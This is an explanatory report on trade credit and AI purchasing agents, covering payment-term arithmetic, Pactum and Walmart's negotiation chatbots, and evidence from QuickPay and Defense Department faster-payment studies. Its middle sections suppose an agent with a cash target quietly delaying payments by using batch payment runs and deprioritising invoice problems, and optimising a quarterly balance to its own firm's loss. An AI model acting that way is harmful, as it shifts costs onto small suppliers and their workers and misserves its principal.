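# AI Purchasing Agents, Payment Timing and Small Suppliers

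## How does the date of a payment move money between a buyer and its supplier?

Trade credit is the loan a supplier makes to a buyer by delivering now and collecting the money later. Businesses that sell to other businesses often give it, usually without thinking of it as a loan. *Can Paying Firms Quicker Affect Aggregate Employment?* (Barrot and Nanda, 2016) puts trade credit in the United States at three times the size of bank loans, using 2012 figures. Some companies now use AI systems to negotiate when they will pay, and such a system can raise payment dates with thousands of suppliers at once.

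The contract normally sets a payment term, the number of days after invoice or delivery within which the buyer must pay. During that time, the supplier has already spent money on materials and wages but holds only an unpaid invoice. That invoice is part of its working capital, the money a firm has tied up in stock and unpaid customer invoices, less what it owes its own suppliers. In an example from Barrot and Nanda, a firm pays cash for its inputs, keeps them in stock for 15 days and collects from customers 30 days after the sale, so it has to finance 45 days of activity with its own money or a bank's.

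Until it pays the invoice, the buyer has both the goods and the cash. Finance departments track payment times with days payable outstanding, the average number of days a firm takes to pay its suppliers. A firm that wants more cash without borrowing from a bank can get it by taking longer to pay.

### Long terms and late payment

A buyer can pay slowly because it has agreed long terms with its supplier or because it pays late. Long terms are an agreed payment period of, for example, 90 days, whether or not the buyer keeps to it. Late payment is payment after the date the contract or the law sets. *Late Payments* (2025), the UK Department for Business and Trade's assessment of options for new legislation, gives the example of a payment on day 90, which is late under 60-day terms but on time under 90-day terms.

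The supplier waits 90 days either way, but if it knows this when it signs, it can try to raise its price or arrange a loan. If it expected the money on day 60, it may already have promised that money to somebody else. The Department also worries that if a new law dealt only with late payment, buyers could lengthen their terms and keep paying on the same day as before.

### What sixty extra days cost

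The price of waiting depends on a firm's cost of funds, the yearly rate it pays, or gives up, to have cash now instead of later. For a firm with an overdraft this is roughly the overdraft rate. For a firm that cannot borrow any more, it is the return on the work it turns down for lack of cash, which may be a good deal higher. The formula is short:

yearly cost of a delay = yearly sales × extra days ÷ 365 × cost of funds

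Suppose a supplier sells £1.2 million a year to one buyer, or about £3,290 a day, and the buyer extends its payment terms from 30 days to 90. The extra 60 days add about £197,000 to the supplier's unpaid invoices. In this example, the supplier's cost of funds is 15% and the buyer's is 5%.

| | Supplier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cash, once | −£197,000 | +£197,000 |
| Cost of funds | 15% | 5% |
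| Effect per year | −£29,600 | +£9,900 |
| Effect as a share of yearly sales | −2.5% | +0.8% |

The cash only moves from one firm to the other, but it is worth more to the firm that loses it, so together they are about £19,700 a year worse off.

The £197,000 moves only once. After the switch, the supplier receives nothing from this buyer for 60 days, and then payments resume at their usual intervals, each 60 days later than it would have been. The buyer therefore gets a single increase in cash, and if it wants another next year, it has to lengthen terms again. The £29,600 recurs every year for as long as the terms last.

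Barrot and Nanda calculate the effect of faster payment. A firm with $1 million in yearly sales and 30-day payment terms always has about $80,000 tied up in unpaid invoices. Cutting the wait to 15 days permanently frees $40,000. In the extreme case of a firm that can fund growth only from its own cash, that would be enough for it to double in size.

The joint loss comes entirely from the gap between the buyer's 5% rate and the supplier's 15%, so it matters whether those rates are realistic. According to the Bank of England's *Money and Credit* (2025), new bank loans to UK companies had an average rate of 5.54% in September 2025, and new loans to small and medium-sized firms averaged 6.18%. *Money and Credit* (2026) gives a company rate of 5.35% for May 2026. The buyer's 5% is about right, but the supplier's 15% is far above the average bank rate for smaller firms. At 6.18%, the same delay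 would cost the supplier only about £12,200 a year, and the joint loss would shrink to about £2,300.

But an average over bank loans leaves out the firms that banks turned away. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) found that even at small banks, where applicants did best, only 57% got all the money they asked for. Of the firms that borrowed from online lenders, 60% said it cost more than they had expected. Barrot and Nanda report that after the 2008 financial crisis, small firms that borrowed outside the banks typically faced rates of 25% and up. The 15% rate is therefore an assumption about a supplier whose bank will not lend it more. Many small firms are in a better position and lose only a little.

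### Why the small firm is sometimes the lender

Given these numbers, it seems odd that a small firm would lend to a large one at all. In the oldest explanation of trade credit, the money goes the other way. A strong supplier borrows cheaply and gives credit to a customer that banks won't lend to. The supplier may know the customer better than a bank does, and it can make more use of the goods if the customer fails. This explanation makes good sense for a wholesaler supplying a corner shop, but much less for a small supplier selling to a multinational.

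*Trade Credit Contracts* (Klapper, Laeven and Rajan, 2011) uses data on both the buyer and the supplier in 29,019 contracts. The contracts were between 56 large buyers, most with sales above $10 billion, and about 24,000 suppliers. The median contract gave the buyer 60 days to pay. The largest buyers got about ten days more than the average, and buyers with an investment-grade credit rating got about seven and a half more. Small suppliers gave longer terms than big ones did. Cheap finance from stronger suppliers cannot be the main reason for this pattern.

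Klapper and colleagues suggest two other reasons, bargaining power and proof of quality. A buyer that pays later can use or sell the goods first and withhold payment if they are faulty, so a little-known supplier may have to offer later payment as a kind of guarantee. Consistent with this, payment terms were shorter for groceries and other goods that buyers turn over quickly, where faults show up soon. The evidence is correlational, and it is less informative about a workshop with a handful of staff because a "small" supplier in the study could have sales of nearly $100 million. Murfin and Njoroge (2015), in *The Implicit Costs of Trade Credit Borrowing by Large Firms*, also studied large retailers that borrow from much smaller suppliers, and found that slower payment was associated with lower investment by the supplier.

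Bargaining power alone doesn't explain why a buyer would ask to pay later instead of asking for a lower price. If a buyer that can borrow at 5% has more bargaining power than a supplier that borrows at 15%, it should ask for a lower price, because that would cost the supplier less for every pound the buyer gained.

Giannetti, Serrano-Velarde and Tarantino (2018), in *Cheap Trade Credit and Competition in Downstream Markets*, explain why a supplier might give a powerful retailer cheap credit instead of a lower price. If the supplier also sells to the retailer's smaller rivals, a lower unit price would let the powerful retailer undercut them. The rivals would then buy less from the supplier, which makes more profit on its sales to them. Cheap credit up to a fixed limit benefits the powerful retailer without making the next unit it buys any cheaper, so it doesn't affect competition. In nearly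 20 million monthly records from 672 Italian suppliers, big customers got extra credit only where they had many competitors who bought from the same supplier. But these suppliers had almost 300 employees and 1,400 customers on average. For a small firm that depends on one or two buyers, the squeeze and the guarantee remain more likely reasons.

### A bargain that both sides could make

In the example, the supplier has to raise its price by about 2.5% to break even on 90-day terms, but the extension is worth only about 0.8% of the price to the buyer. Suppliers seem to charge for waiting when they can. Amberg, Jacobson and von Schedvin (2021), in *Trade Credit and Product Pricing*, found that in a recession with tight credit, prices rose more on products from firms that gave more trade credit. If the supplier passes on the full cost, the buyer pays £29,600 to gain £9,900 and bears the whole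 joint loss. The buyer makes money from long terms only if the supplier cannot raise its price by more than 0.8%.

An early-payment discount reverses the trade. The supplier takes a little off the invoice if the buyer pays by an earlier date. Suppose the contract allows 90 days and the supplier offers 1.5% off for payment by day 30. The discount moves £18,000 a year from the supplier to the buyer. Being paid earlier saves the supplier £29,600, so it is £11,600 ahead. Paying earlier costs the buyer £9,900, so it is £8,100 ahead. Any discount between 0.8% and 2.5% would benefit both, and its size determines how they split the combined gain of £19,700.

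They are better off than they would be under 90-day terms. But if the supplier used to get full price on day 30, it now gives up £18,000 a year to be paid on the same day. A buyer that first lengthens its terms and then accepts discounts for early payment can in effect get a price cut.

Klapper and colleagues turn a discount into a yearly interest rate with this formula:

yearly rate = (1 ÷ (1 − discount))^(360 ÷ (due day − discount day)) − 1

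The 1.5% discount for paying 60 days sooner is worth about 9.5% a year, comfortably between the two firms' costs of funds. Real discounts are often far more generous. A 2% discount for paying 20 days sooner is worth about 44% a year, and the average in the contracts studied was 54%, even with the highest rates capped at 100%. A buyer with a low cost of funds should accept such offers.

But only 13% of the contracts had a discount, and suppliers offered them mainly to smaller and riskier buyers, apparently to collect the money before the buyer ran into trouble. In about a third of those contracts, the discount expired just one day before the full amount was due, so it rewarded paying on time more than paying early. Giannetti and colleagues likewise describe early-payment discounts as uncommon in Italy and not that frequent in the United States. On this arithmetic, small suppliers with large,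 safe customers have the most to gain from offering a discount, but they seldom do.

Unequal power is one obstacle. The Department for Business and Trade interviewed the owner of a pharmaceutical-sector firm with four employees and a turnover of about £1.5 million. The firm always quotes 30-day payment terms, but orders come back with 45 days or, more usually, 60 or 90. If the firm doesn't like it, the owner said, "they'll get somebody else". Such a supplier is unlikely to raise the question of who has the cheaper overdraft.

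The buyer doesn't know what the delay costs the supplier, and the supplier has reason not to say. A supplier that admits to a 15% cost of funds also reveals that it is short of cash, which worries customers. Barrot and Nanda mention customers who reduced their orders after learning that a supplier had sold its invoices to a factor, a company that buys unpaid invoices for immediate cash.

Firms can also face credit rationing, where lenders refuse to lend them more even if they would pay a higher rate. A price rise of 2.5% compensates the supplier in theory, but the extra money arrives on day 90 with the rest of the invoice. The supplier has to pay wages sooner than that. In a survey that Barrot and Nanda cite, more than 90% of small American businesses paid their staff at least twice a month. A buyer that has reached its own borrowing limit can't pay early, however good the discount, unless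 a bank provides the money, as in supply chain finance.

Large buyers may also budget for price and cash separately, with the purchasing team responsible for prices and the treasury for cash. A discount for early payment then improves the purchasing team's figures but worsens the treasury's, and nobody is responsible for adding the two effects together. 90-day terms can look free to the treasury because any price rise that follows comes out of another team's budget.

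### The agent, its principal and the third party

Software could do that calculation. Pactum, which sells AI negotiating systems to large buyers, says that trading one term against another creates more value than settling each alone. It also advertises that taking ten more days to pay for $1 billion of spending frees about $27 million for the buyer, and the same amount has to come out of the suppliers' cash. That figure comes from the formula above without the cost of funds. Pactum illustrates its product with a supplier that moves from 30-day to 75-day payment terms.

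A system of this kind is a purchasing agent, an AI system that negotiates with, orders from or schedules payments to suppliers on a firm's behalf. The buying firm is its principal, the person or firm an agent acts for. A third party is anyone the agent affects who is not its principal. Agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, uses the term for the person the agent deals with, although in everyday speech it suggests a bystander. The supplier is therefore a third party, even though it is the other side of the contract and has a right to payment on the agreed day. The supplier's workers are also third parties, in the everyday sense, because they have no contract with the buyer.

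## What would a purchasing agent do with payment dates if told to improve its firm's cash position?

Suppose a firm tells its purchasing agent to improve the cash position and gives it no other guidance about payment dates. For each supplier, the agent has to decide how many extra days to take. More days mean more cash, but the supplier may raise its price, or it may go out of business and leave the buyer to find a replacement. Paying after the agreed date can also bring legal penalties. An agent that took all of this into account would pick the number of extra days that gives the largest result in this sum:

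yearly gain = cash benefit − expected price rises − expected replacement cost − expected penalties

The cash benefit follows the earlier formula for the cost of a delay, using the buyer's cost of funds. The expected replacement cost is the increase in the supplier's yearly risk of failure multiplied by what the buyer would spend to find and set up a new supplier.

The agent's calculation leaves out the supplier's own cost of funds. In the earlier example of a supplier with £1.2 million in sales to one buyer, going from 30-day to 90-day terms costs the supplier £29,600 a year. That loss affects the agent's calculation only if the supplier reacts by charging more, refusing to supply or failing.

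### Which suppliers wait longest

The extension is worth £9,900 a year to the buyer, so the agent should leave the terms alone if the supplier would raise its prices by more than that. A supplier with plenty of other customers can refuse or charge for the wait. One that sells most of its output to this buyer usually can't, so it gets the longest terms, even though it may well pay the most to borrow.

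The risk that a supplier will fail gives the agent little reason to avoid longer terms if the supplier is easy to replace. A new supplier might cost the buyer, say, £20,000 in staff time, checks and disruption. If the longer terms raise the supplier's yearly risk of failure by one percentage point, the expected cost to the buyer is £200, against a gain of about £9,900. The risk would have to rise by nearly 50 points before the buyer lost money. With 1,000 suppliers like this one and a five-point rise in risk, about 50 more firms would fail each year. The buyer would spend £1 million on replacing them and gain £9.9 million from the longer terms.

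The result is very different for a supplier that makes a part nobody else can make. If losing that supplier would stop a production line and cost £2 million, a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing it has an expected cost of £20,000, and the agent should leave the payment terms alone or even pay sooner. The same agent can therefore give a critical supplier much better terms than it gives a cleaning company.

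Each extra day of delay brings in the same amount of cash. If a supplier barely reacts, the agent has no reason to stop at 90 days and will extend the delay to whatever limit the firm or the law sets. The calculation also considers each supplier separately, which makes long terms look better than they are. When 50 suppliers fail in the same year, replacing them costs more than it would one at a time, and the remaining suppliers may hear about the failures and quote higher prices.

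Long terms can also make economic sense. If the buyer were short of cash and had a 20% cost of funds, the 60 days would be worth about £39,500 a year to it. It could raise the price it pays enough to cover the supplier's full £29,600 cost and still be better off.

*This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes a similar process in Pactum's software. The buyer states the price, delivery and payment dates it wants, which of these it would trade for others, and which limits the software may not cross. The chatbot asks the supplier questions to learn its preferences, then looks for the deal with the most value for the buyer while trying to leave the supplier satisfied.

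### If the firm measures only cash

The sum above is based on yearly profit, but a firm that tells its agent to improve the cash position may judge it by the bank balance at the end of the quarter. The extension would then count as £197,000 instead of £9,900. A price rise would hardly matter to the agent, because under 90-day terms the first invoice at the higher price falls due just as the quarter ends. The agent would agree to pay the supplier's full £29,600, leaving its own firm £19,700 a year worse off.

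The buyer would be better off taking the 1.5% discount for payment on day 30, but the agent would also turn that down, because paying 60 days sooner lowers the bank balance by £197,000.

### Ways to pay later under the same payment term

An agent with access to the accounts department can delay payment without renegotiating anything. The table applies assumed delays to the £1.2 million example, where each day of delay adds about £3,290 to the firm's cash balance. The first and last rows are for comparison.

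| Lever | Example | Change in buyer's cash, once | Long terms or late payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment term | 90 days instead of 30 | +£197,000 | Long terms |
| Start date | Count the days from the end of the month, not from the invoice | +£49,000 | Long terms, if the supplier agreed |
| Payment runs | Pay once a month, at the first run after the due date | +£49,000 | Late payment |
| Invoice approval | Approval holds up payment by 10 days | +£33,000 | Late payment, unless the contract counts from approval |
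| Disputes | Query one invoice in ten, for 40 days each | +£13,000 | Depends on whether the fault is real |
| Discount offer | Pay on day 30 instead of 90 for 1.5% off | −£197,000 | Neither |

Payment runs are the dates on which a firm pays its bills in batches. A firm with a monthly run can pay each invoice at the last run before the due date or at the first run after it. The second option makes the supplier wait a month longer under the same contract. Delays from approval and disputes are harder to judge from outside, because a buyer has to check that the goods arrived and the price is right, and some invoices will always get held up. An agent working toward a cash target can delay payment without inventing a fault, by giving low priority to problems such as a missing delivery receipt.

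Software makers already have agents in mind for most of these tasks. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) simulated a large company with 200 specialized agents, drawing on business processes at the German software company SAP. One agent times payments to maximize the cash position. Others resolve invoice exceptions, track down missing receipts and handle disputes with suppliers, including by rejecting invoices. The simulation does not show which agents SAP's customers use. The agents that track down missing receipts could just as easily help suppliers get paid sooner if the firm gave them that goal.

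### Small accounts become worth negotiating

Large firms have never had the staff to bargain with all their suppliers. They concentrate on the big contracts and leave the rest, which purchasing departments call tail spend, on standard terms. In the example, 60 extra days are worth about 0.8% of yearly purchases to the firm. If a supplier sells the firm £20,000 a year, that is about £160, which would not pay for an afternoon of a purchasing employee's time. Many small suppliers have kept their payment terms because nobody at the customer had time to change them.

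Software makes it worthwhile to negotiate payment terms with smaller suppliers. In 2021, according to Kahn, Pactum had a plan that charged $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. Excluding the yearly license, 60 extra days to pay would cover a $600 fee within a year if the buyer spent at least $73,000 with the supplier. A $6,500 fee would require about $790,000 in spending. At those fees, negotiating with the smallest suppliers still wasn't worthwhile. If a negotiation cost $10, the threshold would fall to about $1,200.

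A lower cost also lets the buyer keep asking. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that human negotiators want to finish because their time is valuable. An AI agent mainly uses computing power, which keeps getting cheaper, so it can start earlier and hold out longer. Pactum offers its customers a button that restarts talks with suppliers who declined or never answered. For a supplier with five staff, every new request takes up somebody's working time.

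Small suppliers did not always benefit when buyers left them alone. Standard terms can be long, and a supplier on 90 days had nobody to ask for 30-day terms. Pactum describes a typical buyer as having a 90-day policy but actual terms that range from 0 to 180 days. A campaign to move all suppliers to 90 days would hurt those with shorter terms and help those with longer terms, if the buyer applied it to both groups. However, Pactum advertises the campaign as a way to extend terms.

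### The Walmart pilot

The best-known deployment began at Walmart Canada. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarizes and quotes the *Harvard Business Review* article on the pilot, which lasted three months and involved 89 suppliers, five buyers and Pactum. Walmart chose suppliers of goods and services it uses itself, such as carts and fleet services. These suppliers had standard contracts that Walmart often didn't negotiate.

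The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Talking Logistics counts the 64% as a share of the 100 suppliers invited, which makes 64 agreements. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the trade body the Association for Supply Chain Management (ASCM), counts it as a share of those that participated, which makes about 57. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated.

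Accounts of the pilot differ on payment terms. Some describe an extension of 35 days, but Talking Logistics quotes the original article's wording as "an extension of payment terms to an average of 35 days", and ASCM also writes "to 35 days". For the supplier in the £1.2 million example, going from 30 days to 35 would move about £16,000 to the buyer, while adding 35 days would move £115,000. Neither Talking Logistics nor ASCM gives the average before the pilot, so the size of the increase is unknown, but it cannot have been close to 35 days unless Walmart had been paying these suppliers almost immediately.

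Suppliers could get something in return for later payment. According to ASCM, Walmart programmed the chatbot with limits on what it could concede, and the negotiable terms included contract termination and expansion of the supplier's business with Walmart. A supplier might value longer notice of termination more than being paid a few days sooner. The published accounts don't show how many suppliers got such concessions or what they were worth, so the agreement rate is little evidence of whether suppliers benefited overall.

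Suppliers seem to have liked the process. ASCM reports that more than 80% called the system straightforward, and that they appreciated being able to think over an offer at their own pace. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, citing Bloomberg, puts the share who preferred the chatbot to a person at nearly three in four. Pactum gives 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. These figures measure how suppliers felt about the negotiation, and a supplier can find it easy and still have to wait longer for its money. Many of these suppliers had also never negotiated much with a person at Walmart. A teaching case by Youngdahl, Patel and colleagues on the Walmart and Maersk pilots, however, lists maintaining supplier relationships among the difficulties.

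Walmart later took the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. ASCM reports that the system reached agreements with 68% of suppliers there, with average savings of 3%, and ran 2,000 negotiations at once.

### What Pactum claims now, and how many firms use such agents

Pactum says that its agents have run more than 50,000 supplier negotiations for more than 50 large companies, and that 63% of the suppliers they contact start negotiating. At Honeywell, an American industrial group, Pactum counts more than 2,500 negotiations covering nearly $500 million of spending. It reports a median gain of 30 payment days "where suppliers improved their terms". This median excludes suppliers that refused, and "improved" means that the supplier waits longer to be paid.

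Pactum says its agents balance the buyer's goals with each supplier's cash flow and can offer early payment or larger orders in exchange. In its illustration of a move from 30 days to 75, the supplier is invited to bid on every future contract. In the £1.2 million example, the extra 45 days would cost the supplier about £22,000 a year, while an invitation to bid is worth nothing until the supplier wins a contract. Pactum's figures are sales material, and it doesn't publish what happened to the suppliers afterward.

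Independent evidence on adoption is thin and uneven. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale. According to Revilla and Saenz's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025), Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, but at Maersk a person approves the final agreement, and Vodafone's system leaves critical decisions to people. EFESO's *AI in Procurement*, a consultancy's summary of its 2026 interviews with 50 European purchasing chiefs, found that nearly all were piloting generative AI but only 5% had scaled it across the department. Those figures cover every use of generative AI, including summarizing contracts, so the share with agents that negotiate payment dates on their own is probably smaller.

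### Do AI buyers get longer terms?

*Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly in three experiments, two with business students and one with professional negotiators. Participants played the supplier, and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. The chatbot got better payment terms and a bigger discount, and finished sooner, when prompted to compete than when prompted to collaborate. Suppliers trusted the competitive chatbot less, were less satisfied with the result and were less keen to deal with it again.

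An agent with a quarterly cash target would count the better terms immediately and give little weight to the lost trust. However, the participants had no wages to pay, so we cannot tell from the experiments how far a real supplier would give way. Whether the item was routine or hard to get elsewhere also made no significant difference, although it should matter a great deal according to the calculation above.

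A much larger experiment seems to show the opposite. The July 2026 PYMNTS article describes a competition led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents consistently beat cold ones, and opponents routinely walked away from an agent built to win no matter what. The two results are consistent if ruthless buyers do worse because their opponents walk away, which a small supplier that depends on one customer can't easily do.

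In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and sellers over quantity and total payment. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available joint value, before counting the cost of delay. How they divided that value depended mostly on how patient each side was instructed to be, which explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. A firm can set its agent's patience freely, even if the firm is in a hurry. The agents did not bargain over payment dates, but the result is relevant because a supplier that is short of cash has a real reason to be impatient.

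An agent may also be able to detect that impatience. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI models in price negotiations against a simulated opponent whose price limit and urgency were hidden. It scored the models on how much value they extracted and how well they inferred both. The leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much value they got from it. In negotiations over payment terms, the ability to infer urgency would help an agent find the suppliers that cannot afford to lose an order.

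### The case for cheap bargaining

That skill would also help an agent find the suppliers that would gain most from early payment. The economist Ronald Coase explained much of how firms and markets work by the cost of making deals. When that cost is high, people leave good deals undone. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could search, negotiate and write contracts so cheaply that many deals become worth making for the first time.

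Small suppliers have many deals of this kind. Undoing the 60-day extension in the £1.2 million example would give the two firms £19,700 a year to share. For a supplier with £50,000 in sales and the same costs of funds, the gain would be about £820. Negotiating the change could easily use that much of two people's paid time, but it would cost less with two software agents.

PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) forecasts that such agents could price payment time continuously, invoice by invoice, provided that the data is clean and firms give their agents the authority to close deals. The buyer's agent would calculate whether paying 11 days early is worth more than keeping the cash, and the supplier's agent would calculate how large a discount early payment is worth. On a £100,000 invoice, at the costs of funds used here, 11 days are worth about £150 to the buyer and £450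 to the supplier, so any discount between those amounts benefits both.

The argument is sound about the total gain, but it doesn't establish who gets it. A supplier already on 30-day terms gains nothing if the buyer's agent first lengthens the terms and then charges the supplier for payment at 30 days.

The supplier needs a competent agent too. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best group never did. A small firm with a cheap agent could agree to a contract that loses money without noticing, although a simple automatic check on profit would catch most of these mistakes.

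Shahidi and colleagues don't expect easier bargaining to improve every market. When software made it easy to apply for jobs, employers received so many applications that choosing the right person became harder. A small supplier with 40 customers could face a similar overload if each customer's agent reopened payment terms every quarter.

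## What happens to small suppliers when they are paid later?

Suppose a small manufacturer sells only to the buyer in the £1.2 million example. It invoices £100,000 a month and spends £95,000 of that on wages, materials and rent, which leaves a profit of £60,000 a year. When the buyer moves from 30-day to 90-day terms, the manufacturer receives nothing for two months but still has £190,000 of bills to pay. If it has £60,000 in the bank, the money runs out in less than three weeks, and it has to find another £130,000, which is more than two years' profit.

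If the manufacturer can borrow at 15%, the extension costs it £29,600 a year, about half its profit. If it can't borrow, the owner can put in savings, postpone buying a machine, pay the firm's own suppliers late or lay off staff. If these measures don't free up enough cash, the firm fails, even though it earns a profit on every order and its customer still wants everything it makes.

Agreed 90-day terms tie up a supplier's cash for as long as the terms are in force. An invoice paid late is less expected, but the shortfall it causes is usually smaller and ends when the customer pays.

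In early 2025, the consultancy London Economics had pollsters ask 1,455 UK businesses how they had responded to late payment in the previous year. Behrens, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Late Payments Research*, give these results:

| Response | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|
| Spent staff time chasing customers | 22% |
| Put the owners' personal money into the business | 14% |
| Raised prices | 11% |
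| Invested less | 10% |
| Started legal proceedings | 8% |
| Sold invoices or used similar finance | 7% |
| Took on debt | 6% |
| Cut staff | 6% |

More firms turned to their owners' savings than to lenders, so part of the harm falls on households and never appears in company accounts. Behrens and colleagues use "late payment" for both overdue invoices and agreed terms of more than 60 days, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two. Most firms with one problem also had the other.

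### Which suppliers are most exposed

Late invoices are largest relative to sales at the smallest firms. Among businesses affected by late payment, they came to 4.6% of yearly turnover, or about 17 days of sales, for those with fewer than ten employees, and less than one day of sales for those with more than 250. But more than half of very small firms give no trade credit, so they never face the problem because their customers pay on the spot. Of those that do give credit, almost one in six called late payment a big problem in a separate government survey in 2023. Among small and medium-sized firms, it was most often a big problem in construction (10%) and business services (9%).

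The Department for Business and Trade analyzed credit data and found that only 33% of large UK businesses pay their suppliers on time, compared with about two-thirds of small ones. A firm that sells mainly to large companies is therefore more likely to be paid after the due date, and also has less say over the terms.

The effect of later payment probably depends most on a supplier's access to cash. According to Barrot and Nanda's summary of Murfin and Njoroge's work, the suppliers that cut investment when they had to give long payment terms were the financially constrained ones. Growing firms are also vulnerable because they have to cover the costs of a larger order before being paid for the last one.

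### QuickPay, a test of faster payment

The strongest evidence comes from a reform that paid small suppliers sooner. In September 2011, President Obama announced QuickPay, under which the US government would pay small contractors 15 days after approving an invoice instead of 30. Barrot and Nanda (2020), in *The Employment Effects of Faster Payment*, studied its effect on jobs. The reform sped up payment on contracts worth $70 billion a year ($64 billion in their 2016 draft), spread across almost every industry and county.

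The official definition of a small business varied by industry and allowed up to 1,500 employees in some. But the median affected contractor had six employees and $600,000 in yearly sales, according to a World Bank article on an earlier draft. A large buyer's purchasing agent would deal with firms like these in its smaller accounts.

Small contractors might have grown after 2011 even without faster payment, because the economy was recovering. Barrot and Nanda therefore compared them with contractors that the reform did not cover. Some were large firms, and others were small firms that were already paid within 15 days, mostly disadvantaged businesses working for the Defense Department and firms on contracts that reimbursed their costs.

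The drafts relied on census payroll data, which Barrot and Nanda couldn't link to individual contractors, so they compared the same industries across counties, according to how much accelerated contract money each had received. This was a weakness noted in the World Bank article. The published version adds records of individual business sites from the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet. Employment grew faster at the sites of contractors that QuickPay covered, and the effect lasted at least three years, which is as far as the data go. Government contractors outside the reform showed no such increase.

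*Can Paying Firms More Quickly Affect Aggregate Employment?* (Barrot and Nanda, 2017 draft) found that each dollar of yearly sales that was paid sooner led to almost 7 cents of extra yearly payroll after four years, mostly from new hires. The 2016 draft estimated 10 cents after three years, two-thirds from new hires and the rest from higher earnings per worker. The lower figure is the better guide. The published article reports that the results for individual sites are similar in size to those from the county data.

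Getting paid 15 days sooner frees about 4.1 cents of cash for each dollar of yearly sales. That can support 7 cents of yearly payroll because the firm reuses the cash for wages each time a customer pays. A contractor selling $600,000 a year to the government would free about $24,700. At the World Bank article's 5.6 to 7 cents per dollar of sales, it would add between $34,000 and $42,000 to its yearly payroll. That is roughly one more job, which is a lot for a firm with six employees, though much less than the doubling in Barrot and Nanda's extreme example.

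### What the hiring implies about the cost of cash

Barrot and Nanda also worked backward from the hiring to the contractors' cost of funds. In their model, a firm has to pay for labor and equipment before its customer pays, so each dollar it spends really costs more than a dollar:

full cost of $1 of inputs = 1 + cost of funds × days financed ÷ 365

If a firm's cost of funds is 5%, being paid in 15 days instead of 30 saves it 0.2 cents per dollar invoiced, which is little reason to hire anyone. At 40%, it saves 1.6 cents. The cost of funds had to be about 40% to match the observed growth in employment.

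At that rate, the 60-day extension would cost the supplier in the £1.2 million example £78,900 a year instead of £29,600, and the manufacturer at the start of this section would make a loss. But the 40% depends on the model's assumptions about how much an extra worker produces, and it describes small American firms soon after a financial crisis. Lenders also disliked government invoices as security because they had to notify two officials in writing and get confirmation from both, and because agencies could cancel contracts for convenience. A supplier to a large private company may find it easier to borrow against its invoices.

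We also can't tell from QuickPay whether slower payment does as much harm as faster payment does good. The harm may be larger, because a firm that suddenly loses cash still has to pay its rent and wages, while one that gets cash sooner can choose when to expand.

### Some of the new workers came from other firms

Barrot and Nanda found that as the contractors hired, other employers in the same commuting zone, an area in which people both live and work, grew more slowly. The contractors' demand for workers pushed up wages, which made hiring harder for firms that QuickPay did not cover. Data on job changes also show workers moving from industries with few accelerated contracts to industries with many.

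Total employment rose where there were many unemployed people for each vacancy, but the net gain was close to zero where vacancies were plentiful. According to the 2017 draft, contractors in those areas also hired less, and job losses at other firms were larger.

The contractors' extra payroll would measure the benefit to workers if all the new hires had been unemployed, but in a tight labor market most of it goes to people who changed employers. Any local business without a qualifying contract could find it harder to hire, so the firms that lost out were not necessarily large or rich.

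The same should apply in reverse when a private buyer pays later. In a town with plenty of vacancies, many of the people its suppliers don't hire will find work elsewhere, although the suppliers' owners still bear the loss. In a town with high unemployment, those people may not find work at all. A buyer that counts every job lost at a supplier as a job lost to the economy will overstate the harm in towns with plenty of vacancies.

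### The Defense Department study

*Do Accelerated Payments for DoD Contractors Help Small Businesses?* (Cunha and Marion, 2021) examined whether faster payment helped small firms win more government work. The Defense Department began moving small contractors from 30-day to 15-day payment in April 2011, a few months before the rest of the government did. Cunha and Marion compared the number of contracts that small and large firms won each month before and after the change, in a sample of more than 7 million monthly records.

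The study found almost no effect for the average small firm. The result was different for firms with a backlog, meaning contracts they had won but not finished. The table gives the approximate change in contracts won by small firms relative to large ones. The study adds one to each monthly count so that it can include months with no contracts.

| Small contractors | Faster payment for small firms only | Faster payment for all firms |
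|---|---|---|
| All | −0.6% | −0.3% |
| With a backlog | +2.6% | +6.6% |
| Without a backlog | +0.1% | 0.0% |

This fits the idea that cash limits how much work a firm can take on at once. A contractor with no jobs under way has few bills to cover, so earlier payment changes little. A contractor with three unfinished jobs may have to turn down a fourth because it can't pay for the materials.

As a check, Cunha and Marion looked at construction and perishable food, where the government already had to pay within 14 days or less. If something other than faster payment had been helping small firms, they should also have won more of these contracts. Firms with a backlog won slightly more, but the effect was about a fifth of that for other goods and services in the later period. Faster payment may have caused some of this effect too, because these firms could also have had other contracts that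 now paid sooner.

Still, the rise in small firms' participation is narrower than the abstract suggests. It appears only among firms with a backlog, which make up about 7.5% of the monthly records. A backlog is also a sign of recent success, so these firms may differ from the others in ways unrelated to cash. Small firms did not submit more bids for contracts reserved for them, and they submitted fewer for the Defense Department's reserved contracts after the government extended faster payment to large firms. Cunha and Marion suggest that small firms may have moved to open competitions.

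The two American studies are compatible because they weight firms differently. The estimate of QuickPay's effect on payroll is an average over dollars of accelerated sales, so firms with a lot of government work count for more. Cunha and Marion count every firm equally in their main result, including many that rarely won a contract.

### How a shortfall reaches the next firm

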